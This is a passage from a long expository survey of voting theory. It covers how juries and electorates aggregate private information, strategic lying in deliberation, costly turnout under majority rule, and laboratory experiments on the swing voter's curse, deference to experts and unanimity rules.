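In the equilibrium behind the table, with 70 per cent landlords, all the tenants vote for B, and so do landlords with a signal for B. About 95 per cent of landlords with a signal for A vote for A. A gets just over half the vote in α and a third in β. Tenants cannot lower A's share in α, because they all vote for B already. To elect A in β, a sixth of the electorate would have to switch to A, which is more than half of the tenants.

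When the groups are almost equal, the landlords follow their signals, about 37 per cent of tenants always vote for A and the rest always vote for B. A gets about 56 per cent of the vote in α and 44 per cent in β. A slim majority can therefore get the outcome it prefers in both states if no more than about one voter in sixteen can coordinate. For a bare majority this limit is Δ/4, so it rises with better evidence. If signals are right 90 per cent of the time in both states, the limit is 20 per cent of the electorate.

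In these equilibria, the tenants keep voting in a pattern that does them no good, because no group of them is large enough to gain by deviating. Limiting group size also brings back bad equilibria. If everyone votes for B, a group smaller than half the electorate cannot change the result, so B wins in α as well. The 2025 result establishes that a good equilibrium exists, whereas the 2023 theorem for voters without opposed interests establishes that every strong equilibrium is good.

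Whether a limit of a sixth or a sixteenth is reassuring depends on who is organising. In an electorate of a million, a sixteenth is 62,500 people, far more than any circle of friends. A national party or a large union might be able to organise that many.

### What the ballots assume, and whether anyone has tried them

Both new ballots are for choices between two alternatives and assume that voters use Bayes' rule and know how signals relate to the state. Schoenebeck and Tao argue that rough predictions would be enough, as long as their median stays between the two possible results. In the hiring example, the median could be anywhere from 55 to 72.5 per cent. Deng and colleagues ask harder questions, because voters must also imagine having received the opposite evidence. The calculation then divides one difference between voters' answers by another, so small mistakes could move the dividing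 line a long way.

Neither paper reports a trial. Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on people, with encouraging results, but their participants had no stake in which answer won and so had no reason to lie. Schoenebeck and Tao suggest starting with groups choosing a film to watch, then asking them afterwards whether they enjoyed it. Such a trial would show whether people can make the predictions, but not whether organised opponents would exploit the ballot in a contested election.

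All these results also assume that groups plan before the evidence arrives and do not share it afterwards. A department whose members could trust one another to report their interviews honestly would not need the Schoenebeck and Tao ballot.

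## Talking before the vote, and turning out at a cost

The members of such a department can rely on one another's reports only if none of them would gain by lying, which depends on whether they would all reach the same decision from the pooled evidence. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* models jurors who hold a non-binding straw poll before the real vote, in which each can announce whether her signal pointed to guilt, and examines when these announcements would be honest.

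### When jurors tell the truth

Suppose three jurors decide by majority. Guilt and innocence are equally likely, and each signal is right 80 per cent of the time. If all the signals became public, the probability of guilt would be 98.5 per cent with three guilty signals, 80 per cent with two, 20 per cent with one and 1.5 per cent with none. If the jurors' thresholds are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, they would all convict on at least two guilty signals and acquit on at most one. No juror gains by lying, because a false report can only lead the others to a verdict she would reject. After an honest poll they all vote the same way, so unanimity gives the same verdicts as majority rule, and the errors that Feddersen and Pesendorfer found under unanimity do not arise.

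If the third juror's threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.7, she wants to convict only if all three signals indicate guilt. Her report matters only when the other two signals disagree. If she has a guilty signal in that case and says so, the others count two guilty signals and convict. She thinks an 80 per cent chance of guilt is not enough, so she claims an innocent signal and they acquit. The lie makes no difference in other cases, because the others convict anyway if both their signals are guilty and acquit anyway if neither is.

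The other two jurors know her threshold, so they have no reason to believe her. If they ignore her and share only their own two signals, they convict even when only one of the signals points to guilt, because guilt is then 50 per cent likely. They convict 36 per cent of innocent defendants, compared with 10.4 per cent if all three jurors had been honest. The cautious juror minds this most, but she cannot make her reports credible.

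Under unanimity, different jurors lie. The cautious juror can block any conviction, so she has no reason to hide a guilty signal. But suppose the juror with a threshold of 0.3 has an innocent signal and the other two jurors have guilty signals. She wants to convict, but the cautious juror will agree only if all three report guilty signals, so the juror with the innocent signal falsely reports a guilty one.

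Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, state the general form of Coughlan's result. If jurors would disagree about the verdict for even one possible combination of signals, full honesty followed by sincere voting is not an equilibrium, however unlikely that combination is. Reports affect the verdict only in close cases, which are the cases that divide the jurors. In a jury of twelve, a six–six split of the signals leaves the probability of guilt at 50 per cent, so jurors with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 would disagree. Disagreement is more likely when signals are less accurate. If signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, jurors with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 disagree both when one of three signals points to guilt and when two do.

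### Not knowing what the others want

In Coughlan's model, jurors know one another's thresholds. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005) shows that jurors can be honest about their signals when they do not. In its example, each of three jurors is either cautious, and convicts only on three guilty signals, or lenient, and convicts on one, and each knows only her own type. Under majority rule, there are two situations in which a lenient juror with an innocent signal can change the verdict by claiming a guilty one.

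- Both of the others are cautious and have guilty signals. The lie brings about a conviction, which she wants.
- Both of the others are lenient and have innocent signals. The lie brings about a conviction that nobody would want, including her.

If signals are right 80 per cent of the time and the two types are equally common, the lie helps her 4 per cent of the time and hurts her 13 per cent of the time, so she tells the truth. Honesty is then an equilibrium if the chance that a juror is cautious lies between 36 and 64 per cent. The range widens to 26–74 per cent if signals are right 90 per cent of the time, and narrows to 48–52 per cent if they are right 60 per cent of the time. More accurate signals widen the range because a juror with an innocent signal then expects the others to have innocent signals too.

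Under unanimity she risks nothing by lying, because she can still vote to acquit if the others turn out to have innocent signals. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that a unanimity rule supports full honesty only when everyone always agrees on how much evidence is enough. They also point out that requiring people to declare their interests before speaking at a meeting removes the uncertainty that made honesty worthwhile.

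These results depend on how people talk. Deimen and colleagues report Richard Van Weelden's finding that uncertainty about preferences no longer guarantees honesty when jurors speak in turn, as real jurors mostly do. The unanimity result also assumes that nobody can check a claim. If jurors could show one another their evidence, a lenient juror could not invent a guilty signal, and a cautious juror would have no reason to hide one, because she could still block a conviction.

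Austen-Smith and Feddersen also assume that everybody agrees on which side a piece of evidence favours, which rules out misaligned voters. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) allows for opposed preferences and finds that honest equilibria exist if and only if people of every type are optimistic that most of the group shares their type. Two opposed groups can both be optimistic if people treat their own preferences as a guide to other people's. The tenants in the housing-tax example cannot be optimistic, because everyone knows that landlords are the majority.

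Deimen and colleagues show that richer evidence can also make lying risky. Suppose each guilty signal places the crime in either the morning or the evening, and three guilty signals are more convincing if they agree on the time. Innocence, a morning crime and an evening crime are equally likely. Each signal is right 60 per cent of the time and gives each of the two wrong answers 20 per cent of the time. Two jurors with thresholds of 0.95 convict only on three matching guilty signals. A third, with a threshold of 0.85, would also convict if one of the three guilty signals gave a different time.

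If she has a morning signal, she would like to claim the same signal as the other two, but she must speak before she knows what they have. The others both have morning signals 23 per cent of the time and both have evening signals 10 per cent, so claiming an evening signal would lose more convictions than it gained. If she has an innocent signal, she does not want a conviction at all. All three therefore tell the truth, although they would disagree about some combinations of evidence.

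### Why the voting rule matters less

Gerardi and Yariv (2006) proved in *Deliberative Voting* that when people can talk before they vote, every voting rule except the two unanimity rules (one vote is enough to convict, or one vote is enough to acquit) has the same set of equilibrium outcomes. If discussion under one non-unanimity rule leads to a certain pattern of verdicts, jurors under any other such rule can produce the same pattern by agreeing on the verdict during the discussion and all voting for it. No single vote then changes the result, so no juror gains by voting differently. Jurors' reasons for being honest in the discussion are also the same under each of these rules, because they depend only on how a juror's report affects the agreed verdict.

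One of their examples has four jurors, two with thresholds of 0.4 and two with thresholds of 0.6, and signals that are right 75 per cent of the time. If two votes are enough to convict, there is an equilibrium in which the first three jurors follow their signals and the fourth always votes to acquit. If conviction takes three votes, the fourth would always have to vote to convict to produce the same verdicts. She would refuse when her own signal was innocent, because her vote would then matter only if two of the four signals were guilty, which makes guilt 50 per cent likely, below her threshold of 0.6. If the jurors can talk, they can agree to convict whenever at least two of the first three have guilty signals. The fourth juror then thinks guilt is at least 64 per cent likely whenever they agree to convict, so she is willing to vote with the others.

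Under unanimity, any juror can still block the agreed verdict, so some outcomes that other rules allow cannot occur. This fits Austen-Smith and Feddersen's finding.

The equivalence concerns only which outcomes are possible. Ignoring the evidence and always acquitting is also an equilibrium under every rule, and the theorem doesn't show that a jury will choose a better one. The equivalence also depends on people being willing to vote for an alternative they dislike when their votes make no difference. Gerardi and Yariv give the example of twelve jurors with no private evidence, nine of whom want to acquit whatever happens and three of whom want to convict. If they all vote as they wish, the defendant is convicted when three votes are enough to convict and acquitted when four are needed. This objection doesn't apply if evidence could change every juror's mind. That is plausible for a jury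 whose partisans the lawyers have removed, but not for an electorate with 40 per cent partisans.

### Discussion in large electorates

Discussion is less promising in elections where voters' interests conflict. Odora's *Deliberation and Voting* studies voters who agree on the correct candidate in some states and divide along ideological lines in others. In this setting, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule once the electorate is large enough.

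But voters do not have to be honest with everybody. Deimen and colleagues mention models in which a divided committee splits into groups of like-minded members who talk among themselves, and Coughlan's condition for honesty holds within each group. By Condorcet's theorem, even weak signals can then give a group of about a hundred strong evidence. In the earlier electorate with 60 per cent aligned and 40 per cent misaligned voters, evidence that good should remove the equilibrium that elects the wrong alternative in both states. This remedy requires people to know who shares their preferences, which is easier for landlords and tenants than for workers who cannot tell whether a reform would help them. (Laboratory groups with mixed preferences are also more honest than Coughlan's theorem predicts.)

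### A mild majority and an intense minority

Talking takes no effort, so it is a poor guide to how much a voter cares. Voting takes time and effort, which people who care more are more willing to spend. Kaplow and Kominers (2024) name John Ledyard's 1984 model among those in which stronger preferences raise turnout. In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) concluded from this effect that when voting is voluntary and takes time and effort, a large election under majority rule chooses the alternative with the greater total benefit, even if most people prefer the other one.

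The model has no unknown state, and each citizen knows which alternative she prefers and by how much. The cost of voting varies from person to person. A citizen votes if her cost is less than her gain from her preferred alternative winning multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election.

Suppose 60 per cent of citizens would gain 1 each from A and 40 per cent would gain 3 each from B. If everyone has to vote, A wins by 60 to 40, although B's total benefit is twice A's. If voting is voluntary and costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, each side's votes are proportional to its total gain multiplied by the chance that one more vote for it is decisive. Let R be the ratio of A's votes to B's. By the square-root rule from McMurray's model, a vote for A is 1/√R times as likely to be decisive as a vote for B, so

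R = ½ × 1/√R.

This gives R = (½)^(2/3), or 0.63. B wins with 61 per cent of the vote, because its supporters turn out at 2.4 times the rate of A's. The ratio is below three because A is behind, which makes a vote for A slightly more likely to matter. This effect narrows B's lead but cannot reverse it, since it disappears when the two sides are level. By the same reasoning, B wins even when 90 per cent of citizens favour A, provided the other 10 per cent care more than nine times as much.

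Turnout in this equilibrium is tiny. If voting costs are spread evenly between $0 and $50, A's supporters gain $500 each and B's gain $1,500, only about 280 people vote in an electorate of a million, and about 140 in a town of 10,000. B wins more than 99 per cent of the time in both cases. No real election of either size has such low turnout, so people must have other reasons to vote. If those reasons bring out mild supporters as readily as intense ones, the result depends more on how many people support each side and less on how much they stand to gain.

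The result also requires costs to be unrelated to preferences. If costs for B's supporters ran up to $150 instead of $50, perhaps because they worked longer hours, A would win with 57 per cent. The published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015), gives conditions on the distributions of gains, costs and electorate size under which the alternative with the greater total benefit wins, and shows that that alternative can lose when they don't hold.

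A supermajority rule gives extra weight to the gains of the side that needs fewer votes. Suppose A needs two thirds of the votes. When A just wins, it has twice as many votes as B, so one more vote for B offsets two for A and is twice as likely to be decisive as one more vote for A. For A to get twice as many votes as B, the total benefit to its supporters must therefore be four times that of B's supporters. If voting had no cost, A would need only twice as many supporters as B.

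### Compulsory voting, ideology and shared aims

Turnout can also provide information that the votes don't. In Krishna and Morgan (2011), *Overcoming Ideological Bias in Elections*, voters care about both ideology and competence. They know the candidates' ideologies but have imperfect information about their competence. Ideology matters enough to determine how each person votes, so if voting is compulsory, the candidate who shares the majority's ideology wins, however incompetent. If voting is voluntary and costly, a large election always produces the best outcome for society as a whole.

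For example, suppose 60 per cent of voters share A's ideology, the right ideology is worth 3 to a voter and competence is worth 1. If B is more competent, A's ideological supporters gain 2 from electing A, while B's gain 4 from electing B. Weighted by group size, the gains are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for B, so B is better overall. A majority would prefer A even if they knew that B was more competent. But A's supporters have less reason to turn out when they suspect this, and if everybody knew it, B would win with about 55 per cent of the vote.

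When all voters want the same thing, the argument for voluntary voting does not depend on whose gains count for more. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Voluntary voting*, found that when voting is voluntary, those who vote do so sincerely in every equilibrium, and that large elections still aggregate information when voting is costly. Under compulsory voting, some voters may have to vote against their signals to correct an imbalance between the signals. When voters can stay at home, differences in turnout correct it instead. In the eleven-voter example, voters have a common threshold of one half, and signals for A have probability 0.9 in α and 0.4 in β. With the same threshold and signals in a large electorate where voting is free, everyone with a signal for B votes, and so do about 48 per cent of those with a signal for A. The right alternative gets 81 per cent of the vote in α and 76 per cent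 in β.

The distribution of costs also matters. Krishna and Morgan show in an early draft that if everyone has the same cost of voting, the expected number of voters stays bounded as the electorate grows, so the wrong candidate sometimes wins. Suppose voters have signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, a right decision is worth $500 to each of them and voting costs $5. About eleven people vote, whether the electorate numbers a thousand or a hundred million, and the right candidate wins about three times in four. If costs differ, a large electorate contains many people whose cost is close to zero, and their number grows with the electorate.

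### Rough beliefs about being pivotal

The tiny turnouts arise because voters know how small their chance of deciding the election is. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) instead gives voters a rough belief about this chance, which depends on the expected number of voters and the expected margin. The paper cites a field experiment in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a close result. In the model, each voter knows which alternative she prefers, and the better alternative is the one with more supporters. She votes if her cost of voting, as a fraction of what she would gain, is below her believed chance of deciding the election.

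If voters' perceived chance of being pivotal goes to zero in large electorates even when they expect a tie, as the true probability does, only people with almost no cost of voting turn out. The side with more such people then wins, whatever the rest of the population wants. If people in large electorates still feel pivotal whenever the race looks close, there are also equilibria with substantial turnout, and in all of them the vote is nearly tied.

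In one of their examples, 60 per cent of the population supports A and 40 per cent supports B. All of B's supporters vote. Ten per cent of the population are supporters of A who always vote, and A's other supporters have voting costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two sides tie at 40 per cent each when A's other supporters vote at costs up to 0.6. If more of them voted, A's lead would make the race look safe, and their belief that their votes matter would fall. If fewer did, B would pull ahead. So there is a stable equilibrium with A slightly ahead and an unstable one with B slightly ahead. In another stable equilibrium, only the people who always vote turn out, and B wins by 40 to 10. Under compulsory voting, A would win by 60 to 40.

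How often A wins in the nearly tied stable equilibrium depends on the form of the belief. Suppose the belief equals 1/(m√n), where n is the expected number of voters and m is the margin as a fraction of their votes. In equilibrium the belief must be about 0.6, so m√n is about 1.67. A's expected lead is mn votes and its standard deviation is √n, so the expected lead is about 1.67 standard deviations. A therefore wins about 95 per cent of the time, and adding voters does not raise that percentage.

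More generally, let the belief be 1/(mᵘnʷ). Keeping it at 0.6 makes the margin shrink in proportion to n^(−w/u), while the chance variation in the margin shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). If u > 2w, the margin shrinks more slowly than the chance variation, and A wins almost surely in a large electorate. If u < 2w, the margin shrinks faster, and A's chance of winning falls towards one half. With u and w both equal to one half, for example, A's expected lead is about three votes in electorates of any size. (Meir and Ghalme's text and table reverse these two cases, but their formula for the margin and their simulation agree with this version.) The majority is therefore more likely to win when people's sense of being pivotal reacts strongly to the margin, because a small change in the margin is then enough to keep turnout in balance.

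Concern for others can have the same effect as a rough belief about the chance of being pivotal. Suppose voters estimate that chance correctly but care about the result in proportion to the number of people it affects. Their stake then grows faster than √n, and A wins almost surely in the nearly tied stable equilibrium. If their stake grew only like √n, A would still sometimes lose, however large the electorate.

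These voters know which alternative they want. Meir and Ghalme think that overestimating the chance of being pivotal is less likely to help people with poor evidence about the state, because those people stay home out of doubt about their own competence.

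## What laboratory elections show

The theory makes some surprising predictions. Uninformed voters should vote against the side with more partisans, even if they think that side is probably right, and some jurors should vote to convict even when their own evidence points to innocence. Informed people vote more in ordinary elections, as the theory predicts, but this also fits a simpler theory in which people vote whenever they feel sure enough. In the laboratory, experimenters decide what each voter knows, so they can often tell which theory a person's vote fits.

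### Offsetting the partisans

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) tests Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of abstention on groups of seven independents. Uninformed voters acted as if they knew about the swing voter's curse, though their votes did not fully offset the partisans' votes. Turnout, winning margins and the share of correct decisions were all close to the model's predictions.

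Their companion study, *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections* (2007), repeated the test with 17 or 21 independents, all students at New York University. Before each election, each independent had a one-in-four chance of learning the state and otherwise knew only the prior. The prior probability of α was 1/2 in two sessions and 5/9 in the other two. The experimenters added 0, 6 or 12 partisan votes for A, and everyone knew how many. Voting cost nothing, and subjects could abstain. Each session had thirty elections, ten in a row for each number of partisan votes.

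Informed subjects voted for the right alternative 99 per cent of the time. The table shows what uninformed subjects did, and its last column gives the lead B needed among them to tie with A in state β.

| Prior for α | Independents | Partisans of A | Voted for A | Voted for B | Abstained | Voting for B in equilibrium | Lead B needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 17 | 0 | 6% | 7% | 87% | 0% | none |
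| ½ | 17 | 6 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 42% | 14 points |
| ½ | 17 | 12 | 10% | 76% | 13% | about 87% | 61 points |
| ½ | 21 | 0 | 9% | 9% | 83% | 0% | none |
| ½ | 21 | 6 | 20% | 42% | 38% | 33% | 5 points |
| ½ | 21 | 12 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 69% | 43 points |
| 5/9 | 21 | 0 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0% | none |
| 5/9 | 21 | 6 | 11% | 35% | 54% | 32% | 5 points |
| 5/9 | 21 | 12 | 18% | 62% | 21% | 69% | 43 points |

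Without partisans, 83 to 88 per cent of the uninformed abstained. With 12 partisans, 48 to 76 per cent voted for B, although they had no evidence for it. The two bottom rows are the hardest to explain with the simpler theory. These subjects knew that α was the likelier state, so anyone who voted on her own beliefs would have voted for A, however many partisans there were. Instead, votes for B rose from 2 to 35 to 62 per cent as the number of partisans grew. Behaviour also changed abruptly when the number of partisans did, so subjects seem to have understood the new situation without trial and error.

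The groups often did much worse than equilibrium play, which would have produced the right choice in more than nine tenths of elections in every case. Without partisans, they chose the right alternative almost every time. With six partisans, they did so in about two thirds of elections when the prior was one half and in more than nine tenths when it was 5/9. With 12 partisans, they did so in about four tenths of elections when the prior was one half and seven tenths when it was 5/9. Each figure comes from only 20 elections, so the differences between the two priors are not very reliable, but the decline as partisans were added is too large to be due to chance.

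The arithmetic of the last column explains the fall. A group of 21 has on average 5.25 informed voters and 15.75 uninformed ones. In β the informed vote for B, so to match A's 12 partisans B needs a lead of 6.75 votes, or 43 percentage points, among the uninformed. With a prior of one half, B's lead in that group was 48 − 21 = 27 points, so A won the average election in β. With a prior of 5/9 the lead was 44 points, and A and B were about equally likely to win in β. Uninformed votes for A reduced B's lead about as much as the missing votes for B did. Roughly one uninformed voter in five voted for A in these elections, though no equilibrium strategy calls for it, and each such vote cancelled one cast to offset the partisans.

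(The draft's breakdown of errors by state places nearly all of them in α, where the partisans of A are right. That cannot be correct, because the voting rates in the same draft give A a lead of eight votes or more in α when there are 12 partisans. The errors must have occurred in β.)

Battaglini and colleagues found the same pattern in the groups of seven, with somewhat fewer stray votes for A, except in the treatment with no partisans and a prior of 5/9. There, 20 per cent of uninformed voters in small groups voted for A, compared with 10 per cent in large ones. They leave open whether stray votes would be even more common in groups larger than those they tested. One reason to suspect so is that turnout in larger groups also exceeded the equilibrium prediction in an experiment on costly voting by David Levine and Palfrey.

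### Leaving it to the experts

In these experiments, nobody knew whether anyone else was informed, and informed voters were never wrong. Members of a city council or an academic department usually know which colleagues understand a question best, and that those colleagues can be wrong. Morton and Tyran (2008) studied this situation in *Let the Experts Decide?* with 141 subjects at the University of Copenhagen, divided into fixed groups of three. One of two boxes held a prize, and each member had a signal about which one. Everyone knew how reliable all three signals were. A correct group decision earned each member 30 points and a wrong one cost her 70, with six points worth one Danish krone.

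When one member is an expert, two equilibria are possible. Either everybody votes, or the two less informed members abstain and the expert decides. Suppose the expert's signal is right with probability p and the others' with probability q. If only the expert votes, the group is right with probability p. If all three vote, it is right with probability

q² + 2pq(1 − q).

In one treatment the expert was right 90 per cent of the time and the other members 65 per cent. The group is then more accurate if it leaves the decision to the expert (90 per cent) than if everyone votes (83 per cent), and the less informed members abstained 92 per cent of the time. In another treatment the expert was right 83 per cent of the time and the others 79 per cent. The group is then more accurate if everyone votes (90 per cent) than if the expert decides alone (83 per cent), yet the less informed members still abstained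 42 per cent of the time. When all members had equally good signals, only 6 or 7 per cent abstained.

This abstention seems to be more than a failure to coordinate, although abstaining can be a sensible reply to a colleague who abstains. In the treatment with nearly equal signals, if a less informed member expects the other one to vote, her own vote raises the group's accuracy from 81 to 90 per cent. If she expects the other one to abstain, her vote lowers it from 83 to 81 per cent. She should therefore vote unless the other is at least 82 per cent likely to abstain, and the others abstained about half as often as that. Subjects lost about four points an election on average by this mistake, which is too little for them to notice easily.

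The worst arrangement is for only one less informed member to vote alongside the expert, because a coin toss then settles any disagreement. If the two less informed members had abstained independently at the observed rate, the groups would have been right about 84 per cent of the time, barely better than the expert alone.

A further treatment had two experts and one less informed member, with the same 83 and 79 per cent signals. The less informed member's vote matters only when the experts disagree, when it breaks the tie. Leaving the decision to the experts is therefore not an equilibrium, and it reduces the group's accuracy from 91 to 83 per cent. The less informed members still abstained 32 per cent of the time. Morton and Tyran conclude that people follow a norm of letting the experts decide, which happens to agree with the theory when the experts are much better informed.

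Among the 72 subjects who met both versions with a single expert, half mostly abstained when the expert was much better informed and mostly voted when she was only slightly better informed. Another 47 per cent mostly abstained in both. Earlier experience also had a small effect. Of the 27 subjects who began with equal signals and became used to voting, 15 per cent kept voting when an expert with a 90 per cent signal appeared. Almost nobody else voted in that situation.

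The result weakens part of the evidence from the elections with partisans. The swing voter's curse predicts high abstention among the uninformed, but a habit of deferring to people who know more would produce it too. The offsetting votes are better evidence, since deference gives nobody a reason to vote for B.

In *Information Aggregation and Turnout in Proportional Representation*, Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2016) found that poorly informed subjects abstained under majority rule and did so more under proportional representation. Under a proportional system every vote shifts the outcome a little, so a mistaken vote always does some harm, whereas under majority rule it does harm only if it makes or breaks a tie.

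### Unanimity and noisy jurors

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, compared juries of three and six under majority and unanimity. Signals were right 70 per cent of the time, and subjects earned the same for a correct verdict whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. In equilibrium under unanimity, 31 per cent of jurors with innocent signals vote to convict in a jury of three, and 65 per cent do in a jury of six. The observed shares were 36 and 48 per cent.

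This seems to support the theory fairly well, since few people who simply voted on their signals would have voted to convict. But a verdict depends on the votes of all jurors, so small departures from equilibrium in individual behaviour compound. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's surprising result is that, in equilibrium, a jury of six convicts more innocent defendants than a jury of three. The observed voting rates imply that the larger jury convicts fewer.

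| Jury and behaviour | Jurors with innocent signals who vote to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, in equilibrium | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| Three, at the observed rate | 36% | 17% | 53% |
| Three, with noisy choice | 40% | 19% | 53% |
| Six, in equilibrium | 65% | 19% | 52% |
| Six, at the observed rate | 48% | 7% | 36% |
| Six, with noisy choice | 54% | 7% | 25% |

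The rows at the observed rates assume that jurors with guilty signals always voted to convict. If some voted to acquit, both correct and wrongful convictions would have been even less likely.

Unanimity therefore protected the innocent much better than the theory predicts, but it acquitted many of the guilty. If every juror voted according to her signal and four votes out of six were enough to convict, the jury would also convict 7 per cent of innocent defendants and 74 per cent of guilty ones. On these figures unanimity is still the worse rule because it lets too many guilty people go, a more familiar reason than the one Feddersen and Pesendorfer gave.

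The rows for noisy choice come from a model that Richard McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, called quantal response equilibrium. An ordinary equilibrium assumes that a person always takes the better option, however slightly better it is. In a quantal response equilibrium she takes it more often the more it is worth to her. In the usual version, if voting to convict is worth d more than voting to acquit, she votes to convict with probability

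1/(1 + e^(−λd)),

where λ measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. When λ is zero she tosses a coin, and as λ rises her choices approach those of ordinary theory. People also know that others make errors, and allow for them.

The table uses λ = 12, with a correct verdict worth 1. In a group of three, a juror with a guilty signal gains about 0.36 by voting to convict, and does so 99 per cent of the time. In a group of six, her vote decides the verdict less often, so she gains only about 0.18 and votes to convict 90 per cent of the time. One stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction, and among six jurors there is a good chance that somebody casts one. The model therefore accounts for the fall in convictions of the innocent as the jury grows, using a single number for how noisy people's choices are. The value 12 is illustrative, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues also used a model of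 this kind to explain why their juries departed from the theory.

The model does not explain why people err. It treats errors caused by a misread screen, boredom or a wrong theory of voting in the same way. Its one free parameter, λ, lets it fit many results, but no value of λ can fit data in which people usually choose the option that is worse for them.

Later experiments have relaxed some features that might have made strategic voting easier than it is in real juries. Guarnaschelli and colleagues told subjects exactly how reliable the signals were. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, left subjects to judge this for themselves, as real jurors must, and compared majority with unanimity rule. Voting still shifted between the two rules in the direction expected if subjects vote strategically. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a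 higher threshold of reasonable doubt than earlier work, and had some jurors vote in turn, seeing the earlier votes.

### Discussion, compulsion and conflict

In an experiment published in 2011, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared groups that could exchange messages before voting with groups that could not. They varied whether members' interests agreed or conflicted, and whether a decision required a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules produced different outcomes, broadly as equilibrium theory predicts. Discussion reduced the differences between the rules and improved decisions under all of them.

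Communication could improve verdicts a lot under unanimity. With nine jurors whose signals are right 70 per cent of the time and a threshold of one half, jurors who cannot talk reach the right verdict under unanimity about 66 per cent of the time in equilibrium. If they pool their signals and follow the majority, they reach it 90 per cent of the time under any rule.

Gerardi and Yariv's theorem shows that this convergence is possible but does not guarantee it. Goeree and Yariv's subjects consistently revealed their signals to the whole group, even when interests conflicted. Standard theory has trouble explaining this, since Coughlan's conditions for honesty fail when members would disagree about the pooled evidence. People may tell the truth because they dislike lying, or because they do not work out when a lie would benefit them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations,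 which have different implications for real disputes, where people have more time to work out when lying would help them.

Sourav Bhattacharya, John Duffy and Sun-Tak Kim compared compulsory and voluntary voting in 2014. As Krishna and Morgan's theory predicts, some subjects voted against their signals when voting was compulsory, while turnout adjusted instead when it was voluntary. Groups made about equally good decisions under both systems, which the researchers suggest is why both are still used.

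Subjects in that experiment received their signals without effort. Real voters have to make an effort to learn, and the voting system affects whether they do. *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* studies this effect with a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment. If becoming informed takes little effort compared with voting, mandatory voting leads more people to inform themselves, because they have to vote anyway. If it takes a lot of effort, voluntary voting leads more people to do so, because uninformed people can abstain, which makes each informed vote more likely to be decisive.

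Most experiments give all independents the same interest, and fewer have examined what happens when their interests differ. MS2Discovery's *The Dark Side of the Vote*, based on a talk by Rebecca Morton, describes an experiment in which some voters were biased and groups could do worse by majority voting than individuals would have done alone. Telling voters how popular each policy was elsewhere helped when a minority was biased and hurt when a majority was. In theory, telling them how well each policy had worked should have corrected the biased voters, but it had no effect on them.

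In the 2025 experiment *Voting in the Dark*, uninformed subjects guessed instead of abstaining when they thought informed elites wanted a different outcome. This fits the idea that abstention depends on trust. Together with the results on experts, it suggests that people readily defer to the better informed but soon stop if they suspect a conflict of interests, and that they judge this conflict better than they judge how much the experts know.

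### Do subjects reason from being pivotal?

Votes could match equilibrium predictions even if nobody thinks the way the theory describes. Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa tested voters' reasoning directly in an experiment published in 2014. A subject voted on the colour of a ball together with two computers, and the majority decided. The computers knew the colour, and both voted red if the ball was red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a known probability and otherwise voted red.

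The subject's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. She should therefore always vote blue, no matter how likely red is. If the ball is red, voting blue does no harm because the computers outvote her.

Between 50 and 80 per cent of subjects did not vote this way, depending on how much feedback they had. Experience and hints did not remove the error. Most of the difficulty disappeared when subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. They could infer what a disagreement meant once it had happened, but did not work it out in advance.

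In 2024 Esponda and Vespa linked naive voting to overbidding in auctions and to some classic paradoxes of choice under risk. In all of these settings, people have trouble considering each possible case separately and working out in which cases their choice affects the outcome.

This is awkward for the theory, because the strategic voter in nearly every model takes this step. The problem is worse because the computers followed a simple rule, while a real voter would have to make the same inference about thousands of people whose strategies she does not know.

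Uninformed voters in the elections with partisans may have come so close to the equilibrium because simpler reasoning leads to similar behaviour. A subject who sees 12 votes for A on the screen can decide that somebody ought to cancel them out, without asking what a tie would reveal. If the uninformed aimed only to cancel the partisan votes, about 38 per cent of them in a group of 21 would have to vote for B against six partisans and 76 per cent against 12. The equilibrium shares are 33 and 69 per cent. In a group of 17, cancelling takes 47 and 94 per cent, and the equilibrium shares are 42 and about 87 per cent. Cancelling and equilibrium both predict full abstention when there are no partisans. The data in the table vary far too much to show which of the two the subjects followed.

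In Esponda and Vespa's ball experiment, subjects have no such route to the answer. Nothing on the screen looks unfair or unbalanced, and a subject can find the answer only by thinking about the tie. Subjects in the jury experiments may have had something in between, since a person who knows that one vote can block a conviction may feel uneasy about casting it. That unease shifts votes in the direction of the equilibrium. The shift is roughly the right size in a group of three but too small in a group of six, where the equilibrium requires a much larger one.

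Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In equilibrium, with six partisans and 21 independents, every uninformed voter votes for B a third of the time. The average would be the same if a third of them always voted for B and the others always abstained, or if half voted for B two thirds of the time and the rest never did. The winner would be nearly as likely to be right in either case, because the outcome depends only on vote totals and individual errors that cancel have little effect. Battaglini and colleagues reported some such differences between individuals, but their aggregate results were still close to the prediction.

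Errors that go mostly in one direction do not cancel out, and they can change the winner. In the larger groups, the stray votes for A always favoured the partisans' side. In the Copenhagen experiment, the less informed members' most common mistake was to defer too much. A theory that predicts average behaviour to within ten points can still predict the wrong winner when its predicted margin is about ten points, and the equal-margins condition often makes the predicted margins smaller than that.

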